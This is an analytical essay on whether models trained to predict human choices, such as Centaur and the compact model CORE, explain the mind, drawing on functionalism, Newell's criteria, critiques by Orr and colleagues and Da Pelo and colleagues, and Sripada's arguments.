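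Whether a system thinks and whether it thinks as people do are separate questions. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the underlying mechanisms are very different, as if two engineers had solved the same problems in different ways. One engineer's machine might reason directly with English sentences, while the other's might first translate them into a logical notation, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent because their thinking does not match ours step by step.

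A small model could also have the right process for one task without having a mind. If people learn about slot machines by updating a running value, a Q-learning program with two values carries out the same step. But the program has no beliefs about anything else and no desires, so few functionalists would say that it thinks.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), Hussain, Mata and Wulff defend the possibility that language models have some kind of cognition, without claiming that it is human-like. They point out that evidence of human-like cognition is also evidence of cognition in general. The converse does not hold, because a model might reason in an unfamiliar way. They also ask critics to apply the same standards to people and models. For example, a critic who dismisses a model's answer as mere memory should show how much the model relied on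 memory, and recognise that people often rely on it too.

It is reasonable to apply the same standard to people and other systems when asking whether they think, since we credit other people with thought without inspecting their brains. But matching answers are stronger evidence of a shared process when they come from two people than when they come from a person and a language model. Two people have similar brains and upbringings, which already make it likely that they reached the answer in similar ways. A language model has a different architecture and learned from far more text than anyone could read.

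## What would a compact model explain about the human mind?

A model can predict what people choose without explaining why they choose it. Psychologists have long argued about what a theory of the mind must do besides predict, and compactness helps a model meet only some of the requirements they have proposed.

### Newell's unified theories

In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, complained that research on human thinking consisted of isolated findings and models. A psychologist might have one model of how people search a remembered list and another of how they solve puzzles, although the same mind does both. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) explains that Newell wanted unified theories of cognition, each using a single set of mental mechanisms to explain results from many experiments.

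The best-known attempts, Soar and ACT-R, are both production systems. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada explains the idea in the interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026). A production system has a description of the current situation and a large set of if-then rules. A robot that makes tea might have three rules: if the kettle is empty, fill it; if the water is cold, boil it; if the water is hot, pour it. If someone drops ice into the kettle, the robot boils the water again, though its programmer never considered ice. Psychologists have used such systems to predict how long people take to read a sentence and which sentences confuse them.

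Newell later listed twelve criteria for a theory of the mind. Centaur's makers claimed it was the first model to satisfy most of them. Orr and colleagues disagree, as the table shows.

| Criterion | Does Centaur meet it, according to Orr and colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Adapts its behaviour to almost any environment | No |
| Operates in real time | Unspecified |
| Behaves rationally, by adapting effectively | Unspecified |
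| Uses vast knowledge of the environment | Yes |
| Copes with errors and the unexpected | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrates diverse knowledge | Maybe |
| Uses language | Yes |
| Has self-awareness | No |
| Learns from its environment | Not in the usual sense |
| Acquires abilities through development | Unknown |
| Arises through evolution | Unknown |
| Could run in a brain | No |

The real-time criterion is a problem for Centaur because the model does not specify how long any mental step takes. Some of its training transcripts give response times, such as 753 milliseconds, but Centaur predicts these as text and takes no longer to predict a slow response than a fast one.

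Several other verdicts depend on Centaur's parameters no longer changing. A person may remember an experiment the following week, while Centaur keeps nothing after the transcript ends. But a model with fixed parameters can still adapt within a transcript. In Sripada's example, a language model given the prompt "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is" infers from the first two examples that it should give a nationality. The "no" in the first row therefore seems too strong. CORE also adapts within a session, by filling its memories, and starts the next session with nothing.

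### Can the model be wrong?

Orr and colleagues' main objection to Centaur is that it has no mechanisms that anyone can state in psychological terms. A theory's mechanisms rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows events to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If people did either, those theories would be wrong. Centaur could learn both patterns from suitable transcripts, so its success does not show that the data came from a human mind.

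Failure would have been equally uninformative. If Centaur had predicted no better than chance, researchers would not have known whether to blame the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or some of its 70 billion parameters. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". Their title borrows "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for an idea too vague to test.

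To show how flexible Centaur is, they calculate that it contains 14 million times more model than data. This figure is misleading because they multiply the 7,000 parameters per choice by 2,048, the ratio of the number of values a 16-bit parameter can take to the 32 options in a choice. Measured in bits, the parameters take up 1.12 trillion and the choices at most 50 million, a ratio of about 22,400, which is still more than enough room to store every choice.

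Compactness partly answers this charge. Orr and colleagues wondered whether 500 million parameters might be enough, and Oh and Gobet's model with 0.6 billion later matched Centaur on held-out participants. CORE is smaller still. Its parameters and the choices it learned from can be described together in about 5.05 million bits. If each of the 7.04 million choices had been between two buttons, there would have been $2^{7{,}040{,}000}$ possible records. Only about $2^{5{,}050{,}000}$ descriptions are this short, so at most one record in about $2^{1{,}990{,}000}$ could have had one, which means CORE could not have fitted just any data.

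But most of the records this rules out are random noise. A compact model might still fit creatures whose memories grow stronger over time. In CORE, stored associations weaken unless something renews them, but its later layers might learn to respond more strongly to weak memories than to fresh ones. Researchers could test this by training CORE on choices from artificial learners that break known laws of human memory. If it predicted those choices as well as it predicts people's, we would learn little about human memory from its success with people.

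Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur's makers did not compare it with any model built in Soar or ACT-R. Centaur outperformed models designed for single tasks, but nobody knows how it compares with the unified theories developed in response to Newell's demand.

Another objection is that Centaur processes a written version of each experiment, while many participants saw shapes or colours on a screen. Orr and colleagues ask whether people would behave the same way if they received the text. They imagine participants reading about 135,000 transcribed trials of a simple reaction task before responding to another 15,000. This test would be unfair because it treats Centaur's training as part of the experiment, although Orr and colleagues insist on separating the two. Giving each person the text of a single session would be fairer, but they know of no data from such an experiment.

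### The assumption behind the match

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about Centaur rest on an unstated functionalism, in which a model that matches people's outputs counts as having their cognition. This is narrower than the functionalism that Block discusses, which also requires the right internal states. The paper acknowledges that the view it criticises is close to behaviourism.

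Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of explaining a machine's output with the theory that explains the same output in people. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but a theory of flapping wings does not explain how an aeroplane flies. Da Pelo and colleagues do not demand an exact replica, and they cite Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. A useful model has to copy some of the mechanisms and leave out the rest.

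To measure how well a model does this, they use a scoring system, the Minimal Cognitive Grid. With their preferred weights, the score comes to almost exactly

$$P = 0.5\,S + 0.25\,G + 0.25\,M.$$

$S$ is the share of a psychological theory's mechanisms that the model implements, weighted by importance. $G$ measures generality. Half of it depends on four kinds of ability (number, reasoning, vision and language) and half on sensing and moving. $M$ measures how closely the model matches people's accuracy, errors and response times. All three range from 0 to 1.

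The grid favours mechanisms by design. A model that implements none of the theory's mechanisms, has all four kinds of ability but cannot sense or move, and matches people perfectly scores 0 + 0.125 + 0.25, or 0.375. A model with all the mechanisms, only one of the four abilities and a match of 0.5 scores 0.656. Da Pelo and colleagues also try other weights, but the score still depends on the chosen theory. If that theory is wrong about people, a model gains points for implementing its mistaken mechanisms.

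Da Pelo and colleagues used a two-stage choice task because Centaur's makers had based claims about both behaviour and brain activity on it. Five language models were given information about the task's structure, but were not fine-tuned on Psych-101, and each had to predict 300 human decisions. The researchers report that these models came close to Centaur's fit, and that some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without this fine-tuning could also match brain activity well.

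The scores are only roughly comparable. Da Pelo and colleagues could not obtain probabilities directly from some of the models, so they asked those models for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. But they used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time. If a model assigns "left" a probability of 70 per cent, it would answer "left" in nearly all 150 runs, and the estimated probability would be close to 100 per cent.

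If the result holds, a model can achieve a good fit in this task without training on human choices, so Centaur's fit is weak evidence that such training uncovered human mechanisms. Centaur may still have those mechanisms. We could conclude that it lacks them only if the other five models lack them too, and whether language models work as people do is the question in dispute.

### Explanation without a full mechanism

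Scientists often accept models that leave out mechanisms. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that Newton's law of gravitation predicts Mercury's orbit closely but does not explain how gravity crosses empty space. Kepler's earlier model described the planets' motions without any forces, yet it explained that Venus and Mercury must show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because they orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. A table of past positions could not explain this.

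Ladyman and Nefdt say that such models capture modal structure, which includes facts about what must happen and what would happen in other circumstances. They are writing about language, but the idea also applies to choices. If CORE correctly predicted how people would behave under new rules, it would have captured some of this structure, even if its mechanism differed from the one people use. So far, the tests cover only new sessions of familiar studies. Ladyman and Nefdt also allow that parts of a model may represent nothing. The phonemes in CORE may be an example, since most participants would have read their instructions rather than heard them.

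Orr and colleagues draw a different lesson from Mercury, whose orbit deviated slightly from Newton's predictions. The discrepancy helped lead physicists to replace Newton's basic concepts with Einstein's. They could learn from it because Newton's theory made predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. A good model of human choices should likewise make claims that a failed prediction would call into question, even if it doesn't describe every mechanism.

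Orr and colleagues go further and call Centaur's generality an illusion, because the model only does one task, predicting the next token. Hussain and colleagues reject this kind of argument. Like Alexander, they compare training with evolution, and they joke that by the same reasoning people would be "just next-child producers". They add that a model may predict human text better if it represents what the writer was trying to achieve.

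This answers the claim that a simple training objective can only produce a simple system. It does not supply the psychological mechanisms that Orr and colleagues ask for, and Hussain and colleagues say they are not arguing that language models have cognition.

### Using a black box to improve a theory

A model that explains little can still show where a theory fails. Suppose a theory predicts that half of all people will choose gamble A in each of 1,000 problems, and ten people face each problem. Even if the theory is right, about 109 problems will split at least 8 to 2 by chance. A researcher who looks for failures in the raw data will waste time on many of these.

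Scientific regret minimisation avoids this by comparing the theory with a flexible network trained on many choices. The researcher looks for problems where the two disagree, revises the theory and repeats the comparison. In this example, the percentages are for gamble A.

| Problem | Theory | People's choices | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 52% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 75% |

The researcher should start with problem 2. The theory appears to fail worse on problem 1 in the raw data, but the network has learned from similar problems, and its prediction suggests that the 80 per cent was mostly chance.

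Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues applied this logic to risky choice in 2021, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices between gambles in nearly 10,000 problems, then expressed established theories as restricted neural networks and compared them with less restricted ones. For example, many theories assume that people value each gamble separately. Given enough data, a network without this restriction predicted choices better, which indicated that the value of one gamble can depend on the other. The researchers ended up with a more accurate theory that they could still interpret. It combines different ways of valuing payoffs and weighing probabilities, in proportions that depend on the gambles on offer.

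Binz and colleagues later used Centaur as the flexible network for a task in which people chose between two products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not, then used these to improve the rule. The improved rule fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Here the rule is the theory being tested, so Centaur does not have to be a theory of the mind.

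A researcher using this procedure will probably miss any pattern the network misses. If the network predicts choices from participants' habit of pressing the same key, it may point to a failure of the theory that has nothing to do with how people value gambles. The researcher still has to work out why the network and the theory disagree.

### From a mechanism to our mechanism

Some thinkers doubt that anyone will ever understand the mind's central abilities. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) calls this view mysterianism and argues that language models weaken it. One of his examples is people's ability to say something new and fitting in almost any situation, which impressed the linguist Noam Chomsky. Someone who passes a clown juggling iPhones can comment on it, though no list of stock remarks could have prepared them. Descartes claimed in 1637 that no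 machine could do this, and Chomsky thought scientists had come no closer to explaining how people do it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was similarly pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, because what someone concludes about one subject may depend on anything else they know.

Language models now hold open-ended conversations and reason about many subjects. Sripada calls them an existence proof of one way to produce such language. This is a good reply to Descartes but a weaker one to Chomsky, who doubted only that people would understand the mechanism. A machine that nobody understood would just be another thing to explain. Sripada accepts that building something is not the same as understanding it, and that explaining a language model would not by itself explain people. But he argues that researchers can make progress because they can take a model apart, change it and retrain it.

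He also thinks that models and people probably share some principles of thought. This argument infers that people use a mechanism from the fact that it is sufficient, and the inference is weaker if many mechanisms are sufficient. If nothing favoured any of them, the chance that people use the same one as the model would be 5 per cent with twenty sufficient mechanisms and 50 per cent with two.

Sripada told Carroll about an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins that the harder and more general a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. There may be many ways to sort pictures into ten categories, but there are fewer ways to sort them into a million. That makes models and people more likely to converge on the same method in conversation than in adding two numbers, where Claude's circuit differs from the school method. But nobody knows how many mechanisms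 could produce a good conversation.

More specific similarities between models and people would help. Psychologists study the conflict between habit and deliberate control with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Sripada's team gave a small language model a similar conflict by stating a rule that reversed red and blue, then having it complete "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". He told Carroll that the habitual and the rule-based answers came from different pathways in the network. The model followed the rule less reliably when the rule was very long, as one would expect of a person. According to the University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, his colleague Rick Lewis found that the way a model retrieves earlier words predicts how long people look at a word.

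Sripada's comparison between language models and production systems is weaker evidence. Each layer of a language model adds something to a vector if the vector contains certain features, much like an if-then rule in a production system. But as Sripada notes, a production system can carry out any computation, so knowing that two systems both work this way rules out very little about what they compute. Engineers also built this arrangement into language models to make training easier, so the models did not learn it from text.

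Even close similarities between language models and people may come from imitation, because the models learn from text that people wrote. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), Brown University researcher Jake Russin says that when a model behaves like a person, it is hard to know whether the two share principles or the model has learned to imitate. CORE has the same problem, since it learned from human choices. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a feature which appears in systems shaped by different pressures may be a general principle of intelligence, but training on human text means that the pressures on people and language models are not independent. A system that developed the same features without any human data would be better evidence of a general principle.

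Sripada also admits it is "an embarrassment" for his position that models need far more text than children do. He replies that two minds may end up alike even if they learn differently. That is possible, but a theory of the mind should also explain how people learn so much from so little.

### Copies of people and conscious models

Predicting how people choose is different from copying a particular person. All CORE's information about a participant comes from a single session, which reveals only a tiny part of what that person knows. A copy of a person would at least have to predict that person better than it predicted others, in situations very different from the data used to make it. Simply describing participants to a language model has made almost no difference to its predictions. Even if a copy passed such tests, it would still be an open question whether it was that person or only behaved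 like them.

Predictive accuracy also does not show that a model is conscious. Sripada thinks similarities between models and people could be evidence of consciousness if consciousness depends on what a system's internal states do. He told Carroll that he goes back and forth on whether something else about brains, such as their rhythmic electrical activity, also matters. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness more likely depends on being alive. According to *AI and Consciousness*, integrated information theory implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious.

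These views differ on what makes a system conscious, but none of them includes how well the system predicts people's choices as a criterion.
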